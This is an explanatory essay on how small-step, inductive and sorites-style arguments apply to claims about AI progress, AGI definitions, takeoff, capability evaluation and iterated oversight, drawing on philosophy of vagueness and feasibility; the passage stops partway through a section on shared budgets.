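# When small-step arguments support conclusions about where AI will end up

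## What a small-step argument is

A small-step argument combines a starting point with a claim about every small step, and draws a conclusion about a distant endpoint. For example, anyone who can climb one stair can climb the next, so anyone who can climb one stair can get to the top of the tower. Many arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) have this form, including arguments that machines can reach general intelligence one ability at a time, that AI will pass human ability gradually, that tests in small increments reveal what a model can do, and that each AI can supervise a slightly stronger one. The logic is simple, and disagreements are nearly always about whether the claim about the steps is true.

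### The form

Number the stages from 0, the starting point, to N, the endpoint, and let P(n) mean that some property P holds at stage n. The argument is then:

1. P(0).
2. For every n from 0 to N − 1, if P(n) then P(n + 1).
3. Therefore P(N).

Line 2 is the step premise, which is that whatever holds at one stage also holds at the next. Mathematicians call this pattern of argument mathematical induction. P(0) and the step premise for n = 0 give P(1), P(1) and the step premise for n = 1 give P(2), and N applications of the step premise give P(N). The name can mislead because "induction" in science and everyday life means going from observed cases to a probable conclusion. Mathematical induction is a form of deduction, so if the premises are true, the conclusion has to be true.

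The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an entry on the puzzle of how grains of wheat ever make a heap, gives the same reasoning in a long and a short version. The long version states each step as a separate premise (if P(0) then P(1), if P(1) then P(2), and so on). The short version replaces these premises with one general statement, as in line 2 above. This is easier to read, but readers can easily forget how much the arguer is claiming. If the argument has a million steps, the general statement combines a million claims, and the conclusion needs all of them.

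Logicians judge such an argument by whether it is valid and whether it is sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, the argument that all toasters are time machines, because all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time machine, is valid but unsound, since its premises are false.

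Mathematical induction is valid, so when a small-step argument ends in a falsehood, one of its premises is false. If P(0) is true and P(N) is false, there must be a first stage at which P fails, and the move into that stage is a counterexample to the step premise. Nobody has to know where the stage is to know that it exists. (Some philosophers resist this reasoning for words with blurred edges, such as "heap". For a property with a sharp definition there is no dispute.)

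One bad step is enough to break a small-step argument, and it can be hard to spot. A well-known classroom example "proves" that all horses are the same colour. One horse is the same colour as itself. If any n horses share a colour, then in a group of n + 1, the first n share a colour and so do the last n. The horses in the middle belong to both sets, so all n + 1 match. This step is correct for every n from 2 upwards, but the proof fails at n = 1 because there are only two horses and none in the middle.

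A small-step argument can also reach a false conclusion if P changes meaning along the way. Let P(n) be "people can check the work of the nth AI". For the early systems, checking means redoing the work by hand. For the later ones, it means reading a summary that the AI wrote. Every sentence may be true in the sense its author had in mind, but the sentences don't all describe the same property, so the argument isn't a valid induction.

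A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone who finds the faulty step in an argument for general machine intelligence has removed one reason to believe in it but has not shown that it is impossible.

### A staircase

A tower has 300 stairs, each 17 centimetres high, and Maria may rest on any of them for as long as she likes. Let P(n) be "Maria can get to stair n and stand there rested". P(0) is true, since she is standing at the bottom. She can climb one stair when she is rested. The stairs all have the same height, depth and surface, and she starts each one rested, so this one fact establishes all 300 instances of the step premise. P(300) follows, which means she can get to the top, 51 metres up.

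This argument is sound because the stairs are identical and P includes being rested. If either condition is missing, the argument can fail even though each stair is much like the next. Without the rests, Maria would arrive at each stair a little more tired than at the one before, and her legs might give out at stair 214 even though it is no higher than the others. If she rested but each stair were 2 millimetres higher than the one below it, few climbers would notice the difference between neighbouring stairs, yet the last stair would be almost 77 centimetres high, about the height of a table.

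### Can, will, and in what condition

The staircase shows that Maria can reach the top, because a chain of steps connects it to the ground and she can climb them all in order. She still might not reach it, since she may prefer the café or the caretaker may lock the door. And if she sets out with a full cup of coffee, we can know that she will arrive without knowing how much coffee will be left in the cup.

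People use small-step arguments to draw three kinds of conclusion about AI, and each kind needs a different premise about the steps. An endpoint is reachable if each step is possible from the one before. AI will get there only if somebody also takes each step. A property such as safety survives to the endpoint only if each step preserves it.

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), sets out one of these arguments premise by premise. It builds on the idea of an intelligence explosion, published in 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good, that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. Chalmers uses AI+ for artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and AI++ for intelligence at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. AI₁ is the first AI+, and δ is the amount by which its intelligence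 exceeds its creator's. Each AIₙ creates the next system, AIₙ₊₁, which exceeds it by at least δ. The step premise is that if AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters (conditions that would prevent the next step), there will be an AIₙ₊₁. A further premise is that if such increases continue without end, they eventually reach AI++. The conclusion that there will be AI++, absent defeaters, follows, in Chalmers's words, "by logic and mathematical induction".

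A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. The qualification "absent defeaters" allows for the possibility that this capacity will go unused. Chalmers assumes that someone with a capacity will use it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Without the qualification, the argument would be a forecast and would need evidence about wars, laws and what people choose to build. Chalmers does not think that facts about AI alone can rule out defeaters.

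The premise that the increases get to AI++ is easy to overlook. Induction allows any number of steps, but the steps may still add up to only a small increase. Chalmers considers diminishing returns in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation in that series is more intelligent than the last, but none gets as much as 22% beyond the starting level. Requiring each increase to be at least δ excludes this series, but then the argument depends on whether every system can produce an increase that large. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured.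 If it succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, so Chalmers restricts it to measures that fit the intuitive idea of intelligence.

Chalmers argues that the proportionality thesis need not hold for every possible system, as long as there is some property φ such that a system with φ can always produce a successor with φ, and people can build the first such system. In his argument, φ is whatever keeps the improvement going. An argument about safety has the same structure with a different φ, such as "does what its developers intend". It needs separate support, because evidence that each system can build a more capable one is not evidence that each will build a well-behaved one.

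### Trends and slippery slopes

A small-step argument is different from extrapolating a trend, though the two are easily confused. Extrapolation starts from measurements and assumes the trend will continue. For example, if a test score has risen by ten points a year for five years, it predicts another ten points next year. It gives a rate or a date, which a small-step argument does not, and its conclusion is never more than probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, counts a plateau near current capabilities, a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all as plausible scenarios for 2030. A plateau would not by itself refute a claim about which steps are possible, since progress might have stopped because the money ran out. Past progress has some bearing on a step premise, because it shows that the steps so far were possible.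 But it supports a claim about the steps ahead only if there is some reason to think they are of the same kind, as there was with the stairs.

Slippery slope arguments are more closely related to small-step arguments. Philosophers have not agreed on how many types of slippery slope there are, according to Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live in conversation in reasoning or in between*, but the distinction between empirical and logical slopes in Jefferson's *Slippery Slope Arguments* (2014) is useful here. An empirical slope is a causal prediction, such as that a country that allows voluntary euthanasia will end up with involuntary euthanasia. The strength of the prediction depends on what is supposed to cause the later steps. Jefferson describes an experiment by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford in which participants judged whether an area deserved the status of Outstanding Natural Beauty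 from the number of animal species living there. A significant number of those who had said no changed their minds on hearing that an area with a similar number of species had received the status, so one decision helped to bring about the next. A small-step argument does not require one step to cause another. For example, Maria's standing on stair 10 does not cause her to climb to stair 11.

One version of the logical slope has exactly the form set out above, with "acceptable" for P. Jefferson calls such arguments invalid and reports widespread agreement on this, whereas Jacquette's *The Hidden Logic of Slippery Slope Arguments* (1989) analyses them as valid chains of conditionals that are sometimes unsound. Jacquette's description fits the standard definitions better, because the argument is valid once the step premise is stated, and any objection should target that premise. Jefferson's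 main point is that a blurred boundary between acceptable and unacceptable acts does not make the acts at the two ends morally alike, and this is true whether or not the argument is called invalid.

### The terms of the AI debates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ in detail, and the boundary is vague. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard because, it argues, human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The endpoint depends on which definition is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that a system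 with excellent knowledge but very poor long-term memory fails the well-educated-adult standard, because it has to match people across the whole range of abilities. The small-step argument about AGI is that if machines can do some of what people do with their minds, they can come to do one more thing, and so eventually all of it.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The small-step argument about takeoff is that each system will be only a little better than the one before, so the whole change will be gradual.

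Capability elicitation means getting a model to use the abilities it has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's list of techniques: careful prompting, fine-tuning (a round of further training) and giving the model tools. The same model can perform very differently on the same task depending on the elicitation, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which elicitation made a much larger difference than the model version on certain tasks. The small-step argument is that if testers have found the full abilities of one model, they will also find those of its slightly stronger successor, and so on for each later model.

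An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. Scalable oversight refers to methods that people or weaker AIs use to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One small-step argument is that people can align a first AI, each aligned AI can use scalable oversight to align a slightly stronger one, and repeating this step eventually produces an aligned superintelligence. A related argument is that many minds at one IQ level can substitute for one mind at a slightly higher level, and that this step can be repeated up the IQ scale.

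### Continuity

A quantity changes continuously if it passes through every value in between as it moves from one value to another. There is no limit on how steeply it can rise. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. A quantity could rise continuously from 1 to 1,000 in an hour. That rise can be divided into 999 small steps of one unit, each lasting 3.6 seconds on average.

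Speed and continuity are therefore separate questions about takeoff. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, notes that a fast takeoff can be continuous and a slow one discontinuous. The chapter also includes predictability in continuity, treating it as a measure of surprise. But predictability is a separate idea, since a smooth change can surprise everyone and a jump can be expected months ahead.

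A continuous rise can be divided into steps as small as you like, but a series of small steps isn't necessarily continuous. A staircase and a series of model releases both consist of small jumps. A quantity can also change smoothly while something that depends on it changes abruptly. For example, water can cool smoothly from 5°C to −5°C, but it changes from liquid to solid when it freezes.

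## What follows when there is no sharp line

One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains do not make a heap. This small-step argument, known as the sorites paradox, has premises that look true and a conclusion that is false. Words such as "intelligent", "general" and "safe" also lack sharp boundaries, so a step premise about AI can look true only because the word it relies on is vague.

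### Tolerance

An argument must meet at least three conditions to be a sorites, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The cases must form a finite series along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as height for "tall". Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, or not noticeably. The word must apply to the first case but not to the last. The argument works equally well in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and taking away one grain always leaves a heap, then one grain makes a heap. Anyone who accepted both arguments would have to say that every pile both is and is not a heap.

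The step premise seems true because of a property that Crispin Wright called tolerance in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975). A word is tolerant with respect to a quantity if a large enough change in that quantity can stop the word from applying, but changes below some size never do. "Child", for example, would be tolerant with respect to age if nobody ever stopped being a child between one heartbeat and the next.

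Wright gave reasons for thinking that ordinary words are tolerant. People pour out a heap of sand without counting the grains, and a word that required counting would be useless to them. People learn "red" from samples they have to remember, so changes of shade too small to remember cannot matter. Adults have duties that children don't, and it would be unfair to impose new duties on someone for being one heartbeat older. Wright concluded that if considerations like these reveal the rules for using such words, the rules contradict each other.

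Wright discusses an objection that compares a vague word to a border that two countries have agreed to draw but haven't yet placed. It would be wrong to say that a single pace never takes a traveller from one country into the other, because the countries have only left undecided which pace does. Wright replied that a sharp line would defeat the purpose of words like "heap" and "child", but in *Further Reflections on the Sorites Paradox* (1987) he limited his original diagnosis to a narrower class of cases. The comparison suits "AGI" well, since researchers keep proposing lines for it and the word would still be useful if they agreed on one.

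### What the main theories do to the step premise

Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. For some number n, n grains are not a heap and n + 1 grains are, so the step premise is false. The boundary depends on how people use the word, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Williamson explains our ignorance by a margin for error. A person can know that a patch is blue only if patches of very slightly different colour are also blue, so nobody can know that a patch just inside the boundary is blue. Even supporters of epistemicism admit that it is hard to believe.

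Supervaluationists hold that usage leaves a range of acceptable places to draw the line, and they count a sentence as true if it is true wherever in that range the line is drawn. Every acceptable line makes some grain decisive, so the general step premise is false. But different lines make different grains decisive, so no individual step, such as "if 4,012 grains are not a heap, then 4,013 are not", is false. The odd consequence is that it is true that some grain is decisive, but not true of any particular grain that it is decisive.

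In degree theories, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. Suppose that "n grains are not a heap" falls evenly from wholly true to wholly false over 1,000 grains. On a standard rule, if B is less true than A by some amount, "if A then B" falls short of full truth by the same amount, so each step is 0.999 true. A thousand nearly true premises then lead to a wholly false conclusion. Some degree theorists call an argument valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise. Even one step can fail that test, since premises with truth values of 0.5 and 0.999 can lead to a conclusion with a value of 0.499. Critics ask what a degree of truth is and what could make 0.499 the right number.

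Contextualists hold that the standard for applying a vague word shifts as people move along the series. Hans Kamp proposed in 1981 that each step is true when someone considers it, but that the general premise is false because no single standard makes all the steps true together. Delia Graff Fara, who combined this idea with epistemicism, gave the example of someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard. Telling apart two trees of almost equal height isn't worth the effort, so the buyer treats them as the same for present purposes. The buyer could do this for every neighbouring pair in a long row, even though the trees at the ends differ by several metres.

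Diana Raffman's multiple range theory allows competent speakers to stop applying a word at different places. In her example, speakers go down a series of ages from 60 to 20 and judge which are old for a ballerina. One speaker may stop saying "old" after 33 and another after 32, and neither makes a mistake. Wherever a speaker stops, the step premise is false for that way of using the word.

These theories disagree about logic and meaning, but none of them justifies using tolerance to extend a word from one end of a long series to the other. So if the only support for a step premise is that such a small change couldn't affect whether the word applies, the argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion. The argument about Maria's climb up the tower had better support because it relied on facts about stairs and legs.

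### Some step makes the difference

If P(0) is true and P(N) is false, there must be a first stage at which P is false. This follows from the least-number principle, which is that every non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member. The stages at which P is false include N, so there is a smallest one, k. It isn't 0, because P(0) is true, so P is true at k − 1 and becomes false at k.

Suppose a rope can hold a 10-kilogram bucket but not a 10-tonne one. If somebody pours sand into the bucket one gram at a time, the rope will break at some particular gram. A single gram can break a thick rope because it adds to the weight already in the bucket.

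The same applies to barriers in AI. Suppose a sceptic claims that developers' current methods will never produce a certain ability, and someone replies that each small improvement has been possible so far, so one more can't be impossible. This reply doesn't refute the sceptic, because if the ability is out of reach, some step towards it is impossible, however much it resembles the step before. But the least-number principle doesn't support the sceptic either, because it needs the premise that the ability is out of reach, which is what the two people disagree about.

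The decisive step may also be too small to notice. In *Wang's Paradox*, Dummett (1975) describes a clock whose minute hand turns 0.1 degrees every second, and an observer who can only notice a turn of at least 0.4 degrees. The observer never sees a difference in the hand's position from one second to the next. Yet after three seconds the hand still seems to be where it started, and after four it doesn't. Similarly, an evaluator who compares each AI model only with the previous one could see no important change in any comparison, even though the last model is very different from the first.

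### How small doubts add up

A premise can be probable without being certain. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives a rule for valid arguments with such premises, and credits Ernest Adams with first recognising its importance. The uncertainty of a statement, written u, is 1 minus its probability. If the premises A₁ to Aₙ entail the conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

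Edgington illustrates the main part of the proof with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which stand for the probabilities of two premises. The matches total 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit lengthwise in the box. The overlap stands for the probability that both premises are true. The uncertainty of both being true is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2. Adding premises one at a time extends the result to any number of them. A conclusion that follows from the premises is at least as probable as all of them being true together, so its uncertainty is also at most the sum of theirs.

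With two premises that are each 99% probable, the conclusion is at least 98% probable. With 100 premises that are each 99.9% probable, it is at least 90% probable. With 1,000 such premises, the uncertainties add up to 100%, so the conclusion could have a probability of zero. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, for example, each ticket has a 99.9% probability of losing, but it is certain that they won't all lose.

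The rule gives the maximum uncertainty, and the actual amount depends on how the premises are related. If 1,000 premises are each 99.9% likely and independent, the probability that they are all true is about 37%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99.9%. In some small-step arguments, a single reason supports every step. If the stairs are all identical, for example, a doubt about whether Maria can climb one is the same doubt for all 300, so it counts only once. But if each step needs its own discovery or safety check, there is a separate doubt to count for each one.

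Edgington has also used a similar rule to explain the sorites, with "verity", or closeness to clear truth, in place of probability. Each step falls slightly short of clear truth, and the shortfalls add up. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, objects that this works only for the long version of the argument, which has a separate premise for each step. The single general premise that covers every step has verity 0 in Edgington's theory, yet people find it compelling, so its appeal can't come from being nearly true. Keefe also points out that people believe each step because they already believe something general, such as that a hundredth of an inch is too little to affect whether someone is tall. They don't go through thousands of steps and then generalise. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines is persuasive in a similar way, since few people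 have thought about the step from the 40th machine to the 41st.

### Wang's paradox and feasible numbers

Dummett's "Wang's Paradox" takes its title from a version of the sorites about numbers, named after the logician Hao Wang. The argument is that 0 is small, and if n is small then so is n + 1, so every number is small. On one reading, "n is small" means that it is possible in practice to write n in ordinary digits. Arguments about what AI developers can do also use phrases like "possible in practice".

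Dummett looks for a way out that keeps the step premise. Rejecting mathematical induction doesn't help, because a chain of single steps leads to the same false conclusion about any particular number. To answer the objection that nobody can follow a proof with so many steps, he redefines "small" so that n is small if people can follow a proof of n + 100 steps. Suppose they can't follow a proof of M steps but can follow one of M − 100. Then M − 100 isn't small, but people can follow the proof that it is, which has only M − 100 steps.

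Strict finitists hold that the only numbers are those people can represent in practice. One of them, Alexander Esenin-Volpin, accepted that a collection can have an upper limit and still have no last member. His example was the heartbeats of a childhood. There are fewer than 2.5 billion of them, but after each one, the next also falls in childhood. Dummett rejected such collections and concluded that the rules for words like "red", which people apply just by looking, are inconsistent, and that strict finitism is untenable. His argument remains controversial. Magidor (2007), in *Strict Finitism Refuted?*, argues that it fails. Montesano Montessori, in *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, finds that some of Magidor's objections fail but that her objections as a whole succeed.

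Another approach is to ask how long anyone could reason with an inconsistent word before reaching a contradiction. Rohit Parikh answered this for the word "feasible" in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971). Parikh added the word to the ordinary axioms of arithmetic as a new term. In this system, 0 is feasible, and if x is feasible then so is x + 1. Sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible, and so is any number below a feasible one. But one enormous number, θ, is not feasible.

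These axioms contradict each other, because adding 1 to 0 enough times gives θ. Induction would normally prove this in a few lines, but Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* that the theory does not allow "feasible" in induction. Parikh proved that if a proof in this theory is short enough compared with θ, and its conclusion doesn't mention feasibility, then ordinary arithmetic can prove the conclusion too. So if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, no short proof reaches a contradiction.

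θ has to be astonishingly large for this to work, because proofs can take shortcuts. Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, gives a proof of only 27 lines that 65,536 is feasible. It shows that squaring a feasible number gives a feasible number, uses that result twice to get the same for fourth powers, and uses the new result twice to get it for 16th powers. Ten more lines are enough to reach 2²⁵⁶, which has 78 digits. A more elaborate proof reaches a tower of n exponents in a number of lines roughly proportional to n, and a tower of just five 2s already has 19,729 digits. Small-step arguments about AI can involve similar shortcuts. A claim such as "if n steps are safe, so are 2n" covers a great distance in a few lines.

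Parikh's theorem means a false step premise can be harmless in all the reasoning people normally do. The lack of errors over short chains is therefore weak evidence that the premise will hold over long ones.

*Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites* (2018) uses related mathematics to build a theory of vague words that keeps classical logic. The theory relies on nonstandard models, which are number systems that satisfy the usual axioms but also contain numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a system, a property can hold for 0, and hold for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, yet still fail for some larger number, because that number can't be reached from 0 in a finite number of steps. Small-step arguments about AI can't fail in this way if the endpoint is a finite number of steps away.

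### No line does not mean no difference

The opposite error is to treat the lack of a sharp line between two things as proof that they don't differ. The Fallacy Files' *The Fallacy of the Heap* describes two forms of this error, which other writers call the continuum fallacy. In the first, someone concludes that the two ends don't really differ, for example that nobody is any balder than anyone else. In the second, someone concludes that one of the ends doesn't exist. Some people have argued that there is no such thing as life because viruses fall between living and non-living things, even though a horse is still alive and a brick is not.

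Both forms come up in discussions of AI. A difference in degree can be enormous, so it would be a mistake to argue that a pocket calculator and a general intelligence have no important difference just because nobody can say when a program becomes generally intelligent. It would also be a mistake to argue that AGI is a myth because no line marks where it begins, though there may be good reasons to avoid the term, such as the claim that human cognition isn't general in the first place.

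When a decision can't wait, the Fallacy Files recommends drawing an arbitrary line in the grey area and keeping to it. A minimum voting age is arbitrary, since people are no wiser on the birthday they qualify than on the day before, but having no limit or arguing about each voter would be worse. A threshold for AI can be reasonable in the same way, even though a system just below it hardly differs from one just above.

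### Whether AGI has arrived

The term "AGI" is vague, and it is also ambiguous because people define it differently. A sorites argument about it can run in either direction. One can argue that adding one skill never turns a system that isn't AGI into one that is, so AGI will never arrive, or that removing one skill from an AGI always leaves an AGI, so a spam filter is already one.

Windows Central reported that in late 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have been achieved, and said of the term that "we never defined that". In his 1902 definition of vagueness, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that this kind of uncertainty arises because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". The speaker has never decided which situations would count, so more information about the models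 would not by itself settle whether AGI has been achieved.

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. Fortune (2026) noted that Fridman had phrased the question unusually and that recent research papers conflicted with Huang's claim. According to TechSpot, Huang also said that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. Soon after OpenAI introduced its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Huang declared on X that "AGI has arrived", The Free Press Journal reported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* compares Huang's claim to marketing, but also argues that several of the ten requirements Marcus has set in a bet describe something closer to superintelligence than to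 AGI.

These people could agree on everything GPT-6 Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A model that can run a company might fail the well-educated-adult standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. In that case, a supervaluationist who considers both standards acceptable would say that "AGI has arrived" is neither true nor false, but that it would still be false in a world with only spam filters. Forrester's complaint about moving goalposts fits the contextualist account. If the standard people use shifts slightly with each new model, they can keep saying "not yet" or "already" for years without seeming to change their minds.

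Researchers can make the term more precise by grading systems or by scoring them. A graded definition has several levels. It might label a system "competent" if it does as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks, and "expert" if it does as well as the top tenth. This is more informative than a yes or no, but each level still has a blurred edge unless somebody specifies which tasks and which adults. A scored definition, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, can show progress between levels, but a single score hides the pattern of strengths and weaknesses. If ten abilities counted equally, a system with full marks on nine of them and no long-term memory would score 90%, the same as a system with 90% on everything, even though the two would be good for very different jobs.

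### Replacing the word with a measurement

Suppose everyone stopped saying "AGI" and asked instead which systems score at least 90% on a particular test. This criterion has a sharp boundary, so philosophers of every school can agree that if any model passes, one will be the first, and we will be able to look up which one in the records. The criterion also lacks the tolerance of the word "AGI", because a model that scores 89.9% fails even if nobody using it could tell it from one that scores 90%.

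Even with a numerical cutoff, what the number stands for usually remains somewhat vague. A body mass index above 30 is a common test for obesity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this test leaves borderline cases, and that weight-for-height charts do too, since they ignore the ratio of fat to muscle. An AI's test score also depends on how the testers run the model. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release. The Next Web (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% in OpenAI's harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 62.7% in a different one. With a pass mark of 90%, the choice of harness would decide whether the model passed. A usable definition must therefore specify the harness as well as the test and the pass mark.

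Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, make "possible in practice" precise in a different way. They replace it with "computable in polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. This removes Wang's paradox, because the definition limits how fast the work grows but not its total amount, so there is no largest feasible number. But a method that meets this definition may still be impossible to carry out in practice. For example, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of n digits counts as feasible, although no computer could finish it for even ten digits.

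A precise definition also changes what the step premise is about. "One more skill can't turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is" is about how people use a word, while "From any system that scores s points on this test, developers can build one that scores s + 1" is about what developers can build. The claim about scores could be true up to 73 points and false at 74, perhaps because the remaining questions need a kind of memory that existing designs lack. Developers would find that out by trying to build the next system.

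## When steps can be chained

Every step towards an endpoint can be possible by itself even when taking all of them is impossible. For the steps to reach the endpoint, a path of allowed steps has to exist, the relation between neighbouring stages has to hold between distant ones too, the available resources have to cover all the steps together, and the gains must not shrink too fast.

### Relations that carry over

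A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "within one tank of fuel of" is not. Suppose a car can go 600 kilometres on a full tank, and three towns lie along a road at intervals of 500 kilometres. Each town is within one tank of the next, but the first and third are 1,000 kilometres apart, which is too far for one tank.

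A driver can still make the trip if the second town has a filling station. Without one, the car will run out of fuel 100 kilometres past the second town, even though a full tank is enough for either leg alone. Travellers care about whether they can drive from one place to another if they refuel on the way, and that relation is transitive.

A person may be able to check one AI's work, and that AI may be able to check a stronger AI's work, but it doesn't follow that the person can check the stronger AI's work. The person also needs a good reason to trust the first AI's report on the stronger one.

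### Whether what is possibly possible is possible

Philosophers still disagree even about whether possibility carries over, so that anything that could have been possible is possible. In symbols, with ◇ for "it is possible that", the principle is that ◇◇p implies ◇p. Logicians call it axiom 4, and Hugh Chandler challenged it in 1976. The debate is about metaphysical possibility, which covers everything that could have been the case, including things that would have needed different laws of nature.

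Yagisawa (2017), in *S4 to 5D*, gives the example of a bicycle whose makers could have used one different spoke and still have made the same bicycle. If they had, they could have changed one more part, and so on through all the parts. If whatever could have been possible is possible, the same bicycle could have had none of its original parts, but many people would say that a bicycle with none of those parts would have been a different one.

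Salmon (1989), in *The Logic of What Might Have Been*, develops Chandler's argument with a table called Woody. Woody could have come from slightly different wood, but not from entirely different wood. Let m be matter just different enough that Woody couldn't have come from it, and let m′ be matter just within the limit that shares as many molecules as possible with m. Woody could have come from m′, and if it had, it could have come from m. So it is possibly possible, but not possible, that Woody came from m. Salmon argues that a blurred limit doesn't rescue the principle that whatever is possibly possible is possible, because there would still be some matter that Woody definitely couldn't have come from, even though it wouldn't be true that this had to be so.

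David Lewis objected that if there is a possible world (a complete way things might have been) in which Woody comes from m, nobody has the right to ignore it when saying what is possible. "Accessible or not, they're still worlds," he wrote. Salmon replied that some complete ways for things to be could never have come about, such as one in which a philosopher is a credit card account. In his view, a world in which Woody comes from m also could never have come about, although it would have been possible if Woody had come from m′.

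Cian Dorr, John Hawthorne and Juhani Yli-Vakkuri defend the principle in a 2021 book. One of their examples is the Great Pyramid, which could have been a little smaller but surely not as small as a thimble. Suppose it is 140 metres tall and that, whatever its height, it could have been 10% shorter. Then it could have been 126 metres tall, and if it had been 126 metres tall, it could have been about 113. After 82 reductions, the height is about 2.5 centimetres.

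According to Phillip Bricker's review of the book, *The Bounds of Possibility* (2023), the three philosophers hold that metaphysical possibility is the broadest kind there is. If something could be possibly possible without being possible, "possibly possible" would be a still broader kind. They therefore accept that whatever is possibly possible is possible, and in many such puzzles they deny that the object would have been equally flexible whatever it had been like. The pyramid could then have had a height from which a further 10% reduction was impossible, so the step premise is false.

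Bricker thinks it is more natural to give up the principle. Suppose a woman could have had one different parent but not two. It makes sense to say that she could have had a different mother, and that if she had, she could have had a different father as well. Lewis's own theory allows for this. On this theory, what could have been true of a thing depends on its counterparts, which are similar things in other worlds. Similarity isn't transitive, so a counterpart of her counterpart may not be a counterpart of hers.

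The debate is about how different one particular thing could have been, so most small-step arguments about AI don't depend on who is right. Developers who want a more capable AI don't care whether the tenth system is the same one as the first.

### Feasible now and feasible later

The question for developers is what particular people can do, and when. In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) treats feasibility as a relation between an agent, an outcome and the circumstances. An agent has the power to bring about an outcome if the agent can try to do so and would succeed by trying. Each completed step changes the circumstances, so it can change what is feasible.

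*The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) gives the example of someone who knows no Portuguese, who can't speak it fluently today but may be able to after studying. The political philosopher David Wiens objects that an outcome like this is already feasible, only by a long route. Silva replies that support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones. Campaigners in the 1980s had no long route that was likely to work, because they couldn't speed up that replacement.

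Wiens's description fits the language student, who controls every step, better than it fits the campaigners. The claim that developers "can" build some very advanced AI could resemble either case, because they may already have a route or may have one only if somebody makes a discovery first.

Vetter (2021), in *Essence, Potentiality, and Modality*, includes chains in the definition of possibility. Something is possible, in Vetter's account, if some things have, had or will have an iterated potentiality for it, which is roughly a potentiality for further potentialities. For example, someone who has never touched a violin can't play one but can acquire the ability. Potentialities can also be lost. Vetter mentions the pianist Paul Wittgenstein, who lost the potentiality to play a two-handed concerto when he lost his right arm. Similarly, one step in a chain can remove something that a later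 step needs. If a company dismissed its expert reviewers because its fifth AI had passed every test, it couldn't use them to test the sixth.

A small-step argument requires each step to be feasible once the earlier steps are done. A step can meet this condition even if it isn't feasible for us now, just as a student who can't speak Portuguese yet can speak it after lessons. A step that is feasible now can also fail the condition, because the earlier steps may use up what it needs.

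### One budget for all the steps

Suppose a project has a budget of 100 and ten steps that cost 20 each. The budget covers any five steps but not all ten, so checking each step separately against the full budget won't reveal the shortfall. In symbols, ◇S₁ through ◇S₁₀ can all be true while ◇(S₁ and S₂ and … and S₁₀) is false.

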